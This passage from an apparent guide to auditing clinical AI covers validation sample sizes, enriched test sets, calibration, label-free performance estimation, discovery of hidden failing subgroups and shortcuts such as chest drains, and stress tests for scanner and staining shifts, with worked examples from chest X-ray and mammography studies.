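At 2% prevalence, the hospital needs about 5,000 random films to get 100 that show a collapsed lung. If the detector finds 90 of those 100, its observed sensitivity is 0.90, but another 100 would give a slightly different result. For an observed proportion *s* among *n* positives, the Wilson method gives this 95% interval, with *z* = 1.96:

( *s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

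| Random films | Collapsed lungs | 95% interval around an observed 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

With 100 positives in the test set, the detector might miss from about 45 to 140 of the hospital's 800 collapses a year. If a subgroup makes up a tenth of the patients in the 5,000-film sample, and collapses are equally common among them, it would contribute only 10 positives, as in the first row. The auditor couldn't tell a detector that misses four in ten of the subgroup's collapses from one that misses almost none. Getting 100 positives from that subgroup would take 50,000 films, or 15 months of the hospital's X-rays.

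Rules of thumb suggest at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number for each model and setting instead. For measures that depend on a threshold, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, suggest a 95% interval no wider than 0.1. Their formula for sensitivity is:

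*N* = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × *p*)

SE is the standard error, which is the interval's width divided by 3.92, and *p* is the prevalence. For the collapsed-lung detector, this gives about 6,900 films. Their formula for positive predictive value gives about 4,500, and the one for specificity gives only about 75. Seventy-five is far too few here, because a specificity interval from 0.90 to 1.00 would allow anything from no false alarms to 3,900 a year. With a rare condition, the hospital should aim for a much narrower interval on specificity.

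These formulas also require the auditor to assume a sensitivity before measuring it. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single guess with a range of plausible values. The auditor can then calculate how likely a study of a given size is to be precise enough, or to identify the best decision. For a model that predicts deterioration in COVID-19 patients, the paper found that deciding whether to use the model would take considerably fewer patients than measuring its calibration precisely. Similarly, if a hospital would accept any sensitivity above 0.75, an interval of 0.83 to 0.94 is already precise enough for that decision.

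The reporting guideline TRIPOD+AI requires researchers to justify the sample size of a validation study, and free software does most of the calculations. The pmvalsampsize package runs in R, Stata and Python, and *powerROC* (2025) describes a web tool that needs no programming.

### Enriched samples

The hospital could avoid labelling 5,000 films to find 100 collapsed lungs by first searching a year of reports. Suppose the reports mention a collapsed lung on 800 films, and the auditor draws 100 of these at random, plus 400 of the other 39,200. The panel then reads 500 films instead of 5,000. For the subgroup, the panel reads 100 films instead of 50,000, although the hospital still needs 15 months of archived reports to find them.

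If the panel agrees with the reports, the auditor can calculate sensitivity and specificity as usual, but the positive predictive value needs reweighting. Suppose the detector flags 90 of the 100 positives and 20 of the 400 negatives. In the sample, 82% of flags are correct. But each sampled positive represents 8 films (800/100), and each sampled negative represents 98 (39,200/400). The flags therefore represent 720 true alarms and 1,960 false ones, so the positive predictive value is 27%, as before.

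Reviewing only a sample of the negatives saves work but makes the estimates less certain. With 400 negatives, the interval for specificity runs from about 0.92 to 0.97, or between 1,300 and 3,000 false alarms a year. The uncertainty in sensitivity is more serious. If the panel finds a collapsed lung in one of the 400 films, and both the original report and the detector missed it, that film counts as 98 and lowers the estimated sensitivity from 90% to 80%. If the panel finds no such film, the auditor has measured sensitivity mainly for collapses that radiologists had already noticed.

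### The Challenge Dataset study

In *The Challenge Dataset*, Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022) built a small enriched test set at Trillium Health Partners, a community hospital system in Ontario. They used it to evaluate a commercial model that separates abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones so radiologists can read the abnormal ones first.

They took the 250 most recent suitable films and added 160 chosen to be difficult or risky, most of which they found by searching reports. A radiologist checked the labels. About half of the system's chest X-rays are abnormal, so random sampling produced positives much faster than it would for collapsed lungs. They calculated that 68 abnormal and 68 normal films would be enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.95 to below 0.85.

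| Films | Number | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's figures | | 95.9% | 93.4% |
| Most recent | 250 | 75.2% (66.8–82.4) | 82.9% (75.1–89.1) |
| Poor quality | 40 | 80.0% (56.3–94.3) | 75.0% (50.9–91.3) |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% (36.1–68.5) | |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) | |
| A single finding only | 20 | 50.0% (27.2–72.8) | |
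| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 20 | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) | |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 20 | 60.0% (36.0–80.9) | |

Even with these wide intervals, the model clearly performed worse than the developer reported. It also missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. Three models that the researchers had trained on public data for comparison missed it too. The equal results with and without a drain are mildly reassuring, but 20 films of each kind are too few to rule out a large difference.

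Part of the shortfall may arise because the software looks for ten conditions of the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest, while the hospital counted any abnormality. The search terms for unusual findings included "bullet" and "mastectomy". This difference would make the comparison a little unfair to the developer, but the hospital needed the comparison because it planned to sort films by whether they showed any abnormality.

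Sanayei and colleagues estimate that radiologists could gather over 80% of the 410 films within six months of ordinary work, and 96% within a year. The rarest would require three years of data. Since about 400 cases is 1% of 40,000 films a year, they suggest as a rule of thumb that a site can collect 1% of its annual volume, though they haven't checked this elsewhere. The rule is a reasonable guide to how fast cases accumulate, but not to how many a hospital needs. A clinic with 4,000 films a year needs as many cases as a large hospital for the same precision, and would take far longer to collect them.

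The set also contains few normal films chosen to be difficult, because the researchers cared most about missed findings. A hospital worried about skin folds that resemble a collapsed lung would have to add normal films that show them. Because people choose the categories in advance, a set like this can't reveal patient groups that nobody thought to look for.

### Choosing measures that match the harm

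Maier-Hein and colleagues' guide comes from a consortium of 73 experts, who agreed on its recommendations through several rounds of surveys and workshops. The user first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties such as how rare the condition is, whether a miss is worse than a false alarm and how reliable the labels are. The user then uses these answers to follow a flowchart, also available as an online tool, to a set of suitable measures.

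The first item is the type of problem. If the detector only flags films, the task is to classify whole images. If it also outlines the collapse, the auditor should test whether the outline is in the right place. Otherwise, a correctly flagged film counts as a success even if the outline is on the wrong lung, and that error could lead a clinician to place a drain on the wrong side.

For whole images, the guide recommends combining measures at the chosen threshold, such as sensitivity and specificity, with one that covers all thresholds, usually the AUROC. When some errors are worse than others, it suggests expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its harm. It also includes net benefit, which puts catches and false alarms on one scale:

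net benefit = sensitivity × *p* − *w* × (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Here, *w* is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of one catch. Over the hypothetical hospital's year, the net benefit is 720 − 1,960*w* catches. If a flag only moves a film up the list, *w* might be 0.05, and the detector is worth 622 catches. If a flag pages a surgeon and *w* is 0.5, the result is −260, and the hospital would be better off without the detector. The detector breaks even when *w* is about 0.37. Clinicians have to choose *w* and may disagree, but they can use the calculation to see whether their disagreement affects the decision.

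The consortium acknowledges that nobody can measure whether one set of metrics is better than another, so it bases its recommendations on expert agreement and worked examples.

### Checking calibration

Calibration matters most when clinicians read the model's output as a risk. A score like the sepsis model's, which runs from 0 to 100, must be converted into a risk before its calibration can be measured.

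Riley and colleagues recommend starting with the observed/expected ratio, the number of patients who have the condition divided by the sum of their predicted risks. If the model predicts 1,600 collapsed lungs in a year and 800 occur, the ratio is 0.5, and its risks are twice as high as they should be on average. A ratio of 1 can still hide errors that cancel out, so the auditor also fits this line:

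log-odds of the true risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the predicted risk

The slope *b* should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low. A calibration curve, which plots observed rates against predicted risks, can reveal errors that a straight line misses. In an enriched sample, the auditor has to reweight the cases before any of these checks, or even a well-calibrated model will seem to underestimate risk.

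Calibration curves are very unstable in small samples. Riley and colleagues assumed that a COVID-19 model was perfectly calibrated and simulated 100 studies of it, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the curves' estimates of the actual rate ranged from about 0 to 30%. An auditor who had only one of these curves could easily have rejected a well-calibrated model.

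Some newer software automates the choice of performance measures. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes an agent that selects measures using the *Metrics Reloaded* guidance. The agent found that a melanoma classifier was overconfident.

### Estimating performance without labels

Labels are often late or expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate performance without them. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) calls this approach promising. Many of the methods use the model's own confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident on average, it should be right about 90% of the time.

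*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called MOVAL that works this way. It uses labelled cases from the model's original setting to correct the model's confidence, with a separate correction for each class so that common classes don't outweigh rare ones. It then applies the same corrections to unlabelled cases from the new site. Li and colleagues tested it on two collections of everyday photographs and one of skin lesions, using artificially altered images or images from other institutions. Its accuracy estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. But its estimates of sensitivity were off by 16 points, and its estimates of positive predictive value by 24.

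An error of 16 points could make a sensitivity of 0.90 look like 0.74. Accuracy is easier to estimate, but it's nearly useless for a condition that appears on 2% of films. The method also does little to reveal the errors an auditor most needs to find. If the detector is confident that a film with a collapsed lung is normal, that film adds almost nothing to the estimated number of misses.

All such methods need some assumption about what stays the same between the two sites. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common assumption that the relationship between the inputs and the outcome doesn't change. For the detector, this means that if a film from one hospital looks like a film from the other, both patients are equally likely to have a collapsed lung. The assumption could fail at a hospital with many emphysema patients, whose lungs can contain large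 air pockets that resemble a collapse. Li and colleagues designed MOVAL for changes in equipment and imaging protocols, and advise against relying on it when the patient population or the definition of the condition differs.

Ranking models may be easier than measuring their performance. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports ranking six chest X-ray models at new hospitals without labels. The best rank correlation with their true order was 0.943, which for six models means that one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order. A hospital could use such a ranking to shortlist products, but even the best of the six may not be good enough. For severe shifts, Li and colleagues recommend labelling a small local sample to check the estimates, so the hospital would still need a panel.

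## Finding patient groups for whom the model fails

The hypothetical detector finds 90% of collapsed lungs. It could miss one in ten in every group of patients, or it could miss half in a tenth of patients and about one in eighteen in the rest. The easiest groups to check are the ones the hospital already records, such as age band, sex, ethnicity, ward and X-ray machine.

### Groups the hospital already records

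A common method is to compare each group with everyone outside it. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does this for sensitivity and specificity with a two-sample test for proportions. Suppose the test set has 200 films with a collapsed lung, 40 of them from an older X-ray machine. The detector finds 32 of those 40 (80%) and 148 of the other 160 (92.5%). The test divides the difference by its standard error, using the overall sensitivity of 0.90:

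*z* = (0.925 − 0.80) / √(0.90 × 0.10 × (1/40 + 1/160)) = 2.36

If the machine made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 2% of the time (*p* = 0.018). That would be fair evidence if the auditor had suspected this machine before looking at the data and had tested nothing else.

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect one false finding on average, even if the detector works equally well for everyone. The chance of at least one is about 64% if the groups are independent. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies to patient groups, is less strict. To use it, the auditor sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 5% × *k*/*m*. The auditor then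 finds the largest *p*-value that is at or below its threshold and flags that group and every group earlier in the list.

Here are the five smallest *p*-values from an illustrative audit of 20 groups:

| Group | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| Night shift | 0.007 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
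| Older X-ray machine | 0.018 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| Women | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

All five groups are flagged without correction, three under Benjamini–Hochberg and one under Bonferroni. Bonferroni limits the chance of any false flag, while Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of flags that are false. Benjamini–Hochberg usually suits an audit better, because a flag only leads to more checking, while patients in an overlooked group could be harmed. However, it assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain ways. *SubROC* (2025), a method that searches very large numbers of overlapping groups, uses Benjamini–Yekutieli, a variant without this assumption. For 20 tests, this variant makes each p-value limit about 3.6 times smaller and would flag no group in the table.

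Combining attributes makes the problem worse. Two sexes, five age bands and four machines give 40 combined groups and 780 pairs to compare. The *meval* paper (2025), which presents software for this kind of analysis, warns that correcting for so many tests can hide differences that matter. It also warns against picking groups to test after looking at the results. The auditor should therefore make a short list of groups in advance, with a clinical or technical reason for each.

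Even when subgroups are chosen in advance, the largest gaps often appear in the smallest groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two prediction models across 158 prespecified clinical subgroups to find where they differed most in how well they ranked patients. The gap for cardiac patients aged 80 or over was 0.31, above the priority threshold of 0.25, but the group was too small to support a conclusion. No subgroup met all the criteria for high priority, with or without correction.

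A gap that remains after correction still needs an explanation. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that groups can differ in performance because they contain different mixes of cases. If older patients tend to have smaller collapses, the detector would miss more of them even if it detected collapses of the same size equally well at every age. The auditor can test this by reweighting the cases so that both groups have the same mix. The gap would matter to older patients whether or not case mix explained it, but the remedy would be different.

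Researchers had repeatedly found a performance gap between men and women in chest X-ray models but had not explained it. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced most of it to chest drains. Among patients without a collapsed lung in a labelled sample from CheXpert, a large public collection from Stanford, 23% of men and 15% of women had a drain. The model gave higher scores to X-rays with drains whether or not the lung had collapsed. When the researchers balanced the test set so that equal shares of men and women had drains, the difference in AUROC was no longer statistically significant. The drain labels came partly from non-experts, and differences in other illnesses may have contributed. Still, a hospital that compared only men and women would have found the gap and probably looked for an anatomical cause.

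### Hidden stratification and shortcuts

Hospital records rarely note whether an X-ray shows a drain, so comparing recorded groups cannot find this problem directly. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named the general problem "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. It occurs when one label, such as "collapsed lung", covers several kinds of case that nobody has labelled separately, and the model may do badly on some of them.

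A radiologist reviewed the errors of a collapsed-lung detector developed with a public collection of 112,120 films and noticed that many of the collapses it missed were on films without a drain. To check, the radiologist labelled every collapsed-lung film in the test set and found drains on 80% of them. The detector's AUROC was 0.94 on films with a drain and 0.77 on films without one, and its positive predictive value was 0.90 and 0.60 respectively.

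The drain was a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being part of the disease. Shortcuts are hard to notice because they improve the score on any test set that contains them.

Reviewing errors is one of three approaches in the paper. Another is to decide in advance which kinds of case matter and label every case by kind. Labelling the Adelaide hip-fracture films this way showed that a model with 98% overall sensitivity caught 90% of subtle fractures. This labelling takes a radiologist a lot of time and can't find a kind that nobody listed. Reviewing errors takes less time, but someone has to notice the pattern, which is difficult when the group is rare.

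In their third approach, the researchers used software to sort the films into clusters. In the cluster with the most errors, 17% of the collapsed-lung films showed a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with the fewest. The same software did poorly on limb X-rays. The model's AUROC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall, but these cases made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, a difference too small to draw attention.

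### How automatic subgroup discovery works

Most later methods have refined this clustering approach. They first use a neural network to convert each film into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar films. Olesen and colleagues take the embedding from the model under audit, so that the clusters reflect what the model responds to. A hospital that can only submit films and read scores can't get that embedding, but it can get one from a separate network. Domino, a widely used discovery method, uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

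*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages networks to ignore variation irrelevant to their task, including differences in how a machine acquired the image. If those differences cause the errors, clustering the images by their embeddings may not separate the affected X-rays.

The software then groups the films. Domino gives each film a probability of belonging to each cluster, and chooses the clusters that make this sum over all films as large as possible:

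Σ log Σ P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × [P(true answer | cluster) × P(model's answer | cluster)]^γ

The inner sum is over clusters. Domino groups films only by appearance when γ is 0 and mainly by the kind of error when γ is large, in which case the films in a cluster may have little else in common. Olesen and colleagues cluster films without using the model's errors. They cluster films with the disease separately from films without it, so the errors in each cluster are either all misses or all false alarms. They then rank the clusters by the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the right answer.

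Next, someone has to describe the worst clusters in words. When Olesen and colleagues looked at clusters from a model for atelectasis, they suspected that ECG cables were acting as a shortcut. They labelled 100 films from each of the best and worst clusters. Among films without atelectasis, cables appeared on 95% of those in the worst cluster and 10% of those in the best. Among films with atelectasis, cables appeared on 50% of those in the worst cluster and 99% of those in the best. This took 400 labels instead of tens of thousands, though the labellers were not radiologists. Cables are easy to see, but a cluster that differs in image texture could be much harder to describe.

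The last step is to check the description on cases that played no part in the search.

### Evidence that discovered groups are worse off

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared Domino's clusters with recorded groups. They fitted the clusters on one set of films and measured performance on another. A model that detects enlarged hearts on CheXpert films was less than 60% accurate on some of the 15 clusters and around 90% accurate on most. None of the 20 recorded attributes, which included age, sex, other illnesses and visible devices, revealed a group with accuracy that low. In a collection of skin lesions, accuracy was 5% on one cluster of 738.

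The skin result is less alarming than it looks. Only 17 of the 738 lesions were malignant, so a model that called every lesion malignant would have been right 2.3% of the time. Domino uses the model's answers to form clusters, so it may have just grouped lesions that the model had flagged. Most flags for a rare disease are false, so accuracy in any such cluster would be very low. Bissoto and colleagues also averaged each film's results over all its recorded attributes, which narrows the range of results across recorded groups. Their better evidence comes from a test with two artificial marks on the films, one recorded and one hidden. Comparing films with and without the recorded mark missed the larger failure, while Domino found clusters that matched it.

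In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) combine each image with its radiology report and stored technical data. They convert the technical data into short phrases, encode everything with one medical network, join the embeddings and cluster them with a version of Domino. To describe a cluster, their software compares its reports and technical data with those of correctly classified images and lists words more distinctive of the errors.

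They tested this on MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public set of chest X-rays, by deliberately training faulty models. One model, for collapsed lungs, was trained on data in which tubes and other devices were associated with healthy lungs. Another, for enlarged hearts, was trained on very few positive films taken from the side. A third, for any abnormality, was trained on frontal films on which 30% of the positive labels were wrong. They ran each test 100 times with 1,000 training films and 300 test films, of which 20% came from the group on which the model was meant to fail.

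The table gives the share of a cluster's ten most typical films that belonged to the sabotaged group. The baseline is that group's share of all misclassified films, without clustering.

| Data used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and technical data | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Image, report and technical data | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
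| Report and technical data | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Technical data only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Baseline | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The extra data helped most with side views, but an ordinary comparison of recorded groups would also have found that failure, because the technical data include the view. Adding technical data to the image gave a modest improvement for devices, which are closer to a true hidden subgroup. For wrong labels, only three of the seven combinations tested beat the baseline, and more than half the runs with technical data alone produced no usable cluster.

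The word lists were more impressive, with "tube" and "line" for devices and "lateral" for side views. For the frontal films with wrong labels, the software picked out "portable", while the baseline produced only "normal". "Portable" makes sense because portable machines take frontal films.

These scores probably overstate what a hospital would get. In each run, the researchers reported whichever of up to five clusters best matched the group they had sabotaged. An auditor wouldn't know which group the model fails on and would have to investigate every cluster.

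Another approach starts with groups that already have names. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, which estimates missing attributes such as age band or image quality from the image itself and uses a small labelled set to correct the estimates. The auditor can then compare the model's performance across the estimated groups. A clinician can understand "poor focus" more easily than "cluster 7", but CAPRA can only find failures related to the attributes someone chose.

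### G-AUDIT examines the data instead of the model

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT, a method that looks for possible shortcuts without testing the clinical model (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026). G-AUDIT gives every recorded attribute two scores.

**Utility** measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the answer. It is the mutual information between the two, adjusted for chance. Suppose a dataset has 100 films with a collapsed lung and 100 without, and drains appear on 80 of the first group and 10 of the second. The two answers are equally likely at first, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Knowing whether a film shows a drain reduces it to 0.60 bits on average, so the utility before adjustment is 0.40 bits. If drains were equally common in both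 groups, it would be 0.

**Detectability** measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the image, text or patient record. G-AUDIT trains a separate model to predict the attribute and tests it on cases it was not trained on. When the disease affects the image, as with X-rays, G-AUDIT trains separately on cases with and without the disease, because the model could otherwise infer the attribute from signs of the disease.

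An attribute needs high scores on both measures to be a likely shortcut. The first test used 25,331 images of skin lesions from the public ISIC 2019 collection, labelled benign or malignant:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.86 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.89 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.87 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.11 |
| Site on the body | 0.012 | 0.17 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.17 |
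| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.42 |

Image height and width have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. The researchers had resized all the images, so other traces of the original format must have remained. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of a skin cancer dataset in which one clinic treated mostly high-risk patients, used a different camera from the other clinic and often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer and then do badly on smartphone photographs.

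The second test used 5,201 passages from Johns Hopkins medical records, labelled for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. The third test used 34,386 intensive care records to predict death. The most detectable attributes included ventilator use, drugs that raise blood pressure and a missing temperature reading. Ventilator use and these drugs are also signs of severe illness. Drenkow and colleagues acknowledge that an expert has to decide whether a high-scoring attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate clue.

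Researchers estimated the possible damage by inserting an artificial mark with a chosen utility into the training data, then reversing its relationship with the answer at test time. When the mark's utility matched that of the highest-scoring real attributes, AUROC fell by about 0.2 for skin lesions and by as much as 0.2 for intensive care. This is a deliberately bad case, since the mark is perfectly detectable and the reversal is complete.

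A hospital usually can't get the vendor's training data, but it can run G-AUDIT on its own test set. If drains or a particular scanner predict the answer there, a model that relies on them could pass the local test for the wrong reason. G-AUDIT's scores don't show whether a given model uses the shortcut, or whether the model works equally well for every group. Skin colour had no utility in the ISIC data, but a model could still perform badly on dark skin.

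Drenkow and colleagues write that their procedure would find shortcuts like chest drains automatically, but it can do so only if the dataset records them. In the original case, a radiologist had to notice the drains first.

Other software searches a model's embeddings for signs of shortcuts. *ShortKit-ML* compares 12 such detectors and finds agreement among them more reliable than any one alone. In artificial data with no shortcut, three of the 12 reported one. Requiring at least seven to agree removed those false alarms but would also have missed a weak, real shortcut that only five detected.

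### Whether people interpret the clusters correctly

All these tools depend on someone drawing the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detects objects in everyday photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of 20 photographs, chosen by Domino, by a similar method called PlaneSpot or at random from the model's errors. For each set, they described the kind of photograph that seemed to cause errors, such as broccoli on pizza. The researchers counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on matching photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of that object in general.

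Among the 136 descriptions with enough matching photographs, 73% of those from Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Discovery software therefore seems to help, but even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the photographs in a cluster. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the software selects errors. Suppose a cluster contains 20 missed collapses, all in patients with pacemakers. The detector may have caught the collapse in 200 other patients with pacemakers, but those films are not in the cluster.

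The three students who looked at each set also often disagreed. All three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%. Radiologists might do better with X-rays than students did with photographs, since they know which features matter. But they would still see a selection of errors, so their descriptions would need the same check.

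### Telling a failure mode from noise

A cluster can have a high error rate by chance alone. If a detector misses 10% of collapses in every kind of patient, and an auditor sorts the positive films into 15 clusters of 20, there is nearly an even chance that at least one cluster has a miss rate of 25% or more. Software that uses errors to form the clusters will produce clusters with even higher miss rates. A cluster's error rate in the data used to find it is therefore poor evidence that the model fails for that group of patients, however high the rate is.

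Suppose the software finds a cluster of 40 collapsed lungs of which the detector missed 16, and a radiologist notices that the air is mostly at the very top of the lung, behind the collarbone. The auditor writes this down as a rule. A second radiologist then applies it to 100 new films with a collapsed lung, without seeing the detector's output, and finds that 30 fit. There are two ways this could turn out:

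| | Missed among the 30 that fit | Missed among the other 70 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 9 (30%) | 4 (6%) | Probably a failure mode |
| Second outcome | 3 (10%) | 7 (10%) | Probably noise |

In the first outcome, the *p*-value is about 0.001. The auditor tested only one rule on new films, so the *p*-value needs no correction for all the clusters the software considered. If the auditor had tested five rules, the Bonferroni threshold would be 1%, and this result would still be significant. The miss rate is 30% (95% interval 17% to 48%), down from 40%. A drop is expected because the cluster was chosen for being the worst.

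If the second radiologist can't tell which films belong in the cluster, it isn't yet useful as a failure mode, because staff couldn't recognise the affected patients either. Confirming the cluster also doesn't establish why the model fails. Air at the top of the lung may simply occur more often in small collapses. To find out, the auditor would have to compare collapses of similar size.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested this kind of check on a language model's errors instead of medical images. Its procedure, JANUS, compares the error gap for each property with the gaps for decoys, which are copies of the properties shuffled at random among the cases. It then requires a gap of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on held-out cases. In simulations of one audit with no real patterns, JANUS selected at least one property 11% of the time before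 the held-out check and confirmed at least one 3.3% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check produced fewer of these false positives, at 5.4% and 1.4%.

Missed patterns were a bigger problem. With about 80 cases for the search and 80 for the check, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points in only 9% of simulations. It reached an 80% success rate only when the difference was about 36 points. A hospital with 100 new positive films would face a similar limit, so a cluster that fails the check may still be real. If a missed diagnosis in those patients could be fatal, the auditor should collect more films that fit the cluster's description before dismissing the cluster.

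## Testing the model under changed equipment, records and thresholds

A model can do well on a hospital's current films and still go wrong when the hospital replaces an X-ray machine. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it meets in use. Common sources include:

- **Scanners.** Machines differ in resolution, contrast and the processing they apply before anyone sees the image.
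- **Staining.** Pathology laboratories dye tissue to make cells visible, and the colour and strength vary with the recipe and the batch.
- **Lighting.** A mole photographed with a phone in a dim room looks different from one under a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light.
- **Compression.** Shrinking image files can remove fine detail, such as the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung.
- **Coding practice.** Hospitals may record one diagnosis under different codes or one blood test in different units.
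- **Patient mix.** Age, other illnesses and the severity of the condition vary between sites.
- **Time.** Any of these can change over the years. Bellibatlu and colleagues give the example of a large US health survey whose 2024 edition dropped its questions on blood pressure and cholesterol, so a heart disease model that relied on them could not run unchanged.

### Same ranking, different scores

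*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss screening mammograms from three models of machine. With a single threshold of 23 out of 100, the AI flagged 23.5% of the Siemens images, 22.7% of the GE images and 5.0% of the Philips images. It caught about 90% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines and 66% on the Philips.

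Separate thresholds of 37, 30 and 16 reduced the share of flagged images from 18.6% to 12.7% overall and raised sensitivity on the Philips machine to 77%. The 77% figure is based on only 35 cancers, and it may be too high because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. They conclude that some machines need their own threshold and that others may be unsuitable for the AI.

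Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, set the threshold for Google's mammography AI using data from 2016, then ran it at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. Its AUROC was 0.98 in both years. But at the two screening services, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. After about two weeks, the team changed the threshold, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

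Pathologists can isolate the scanner's effect by scanning the same slide on several machines. *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (2026) and *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) both cite research in which rescanning left the AUROC largely stable but shifted the predicted probabilities. A fixed threshold would then give a different sensitivity on each scanner. *SCORPION* (2025) provides 480 tissue samples for such tests, each scanned on five machines. Repeating chest X-rays on five machines would expose patients to extra radiation, so auditors mostly have to simulate the change of machine.

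### How to run a stress test

A stress test re-runs the model on deliberately altered copies of cases with known answers. For the collapsed-lung detector, it would go like this:

1. **Choose the alterations.** The auditor lists changes the hospital can foresee, such as a new X-ray machine or stronger file compression. Kuhn and Buettner's software agent proposes alterations and ranges from a description of the clinic.
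2. **Set realistic ranges.** The auditor measures how much brightness, contrast and sharpness already vary between the hospital's machines and goes a little further. A radiologist checks some of the altered films, because if the collapse is no longer visible, the film's label is wrong.
3. **Re-run the model.** Each film goes through at several levels of severity, with the operating threshold unchanged.
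4. **Plot performance against severity.** The plot should show sensitivity and specificity as well as the AUROC, which would have missed the problem in London.

Choosing realistic ranges is probably the hardest step. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, based theirs on measurements. They used a public collection of tissue stained in 13 ways, excluding stains they considered unrealistically dark. From the rest, they picked the palest and strongest stains, and the pairs of dyes with the most and least similar colours. They then recoloured slides from 738 bowel cancer patients to match each of the four.

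On these slides, they ran 306 models that predict whether a tumour has a particular DNA repair fault. The gap between a model's best and worst AUROC ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. Models with a higher AUROC on the original slides tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the correlation was only −0.22. A hospital that bought a model based on accuracy alone could easily end up with one that was sensitive to staining.

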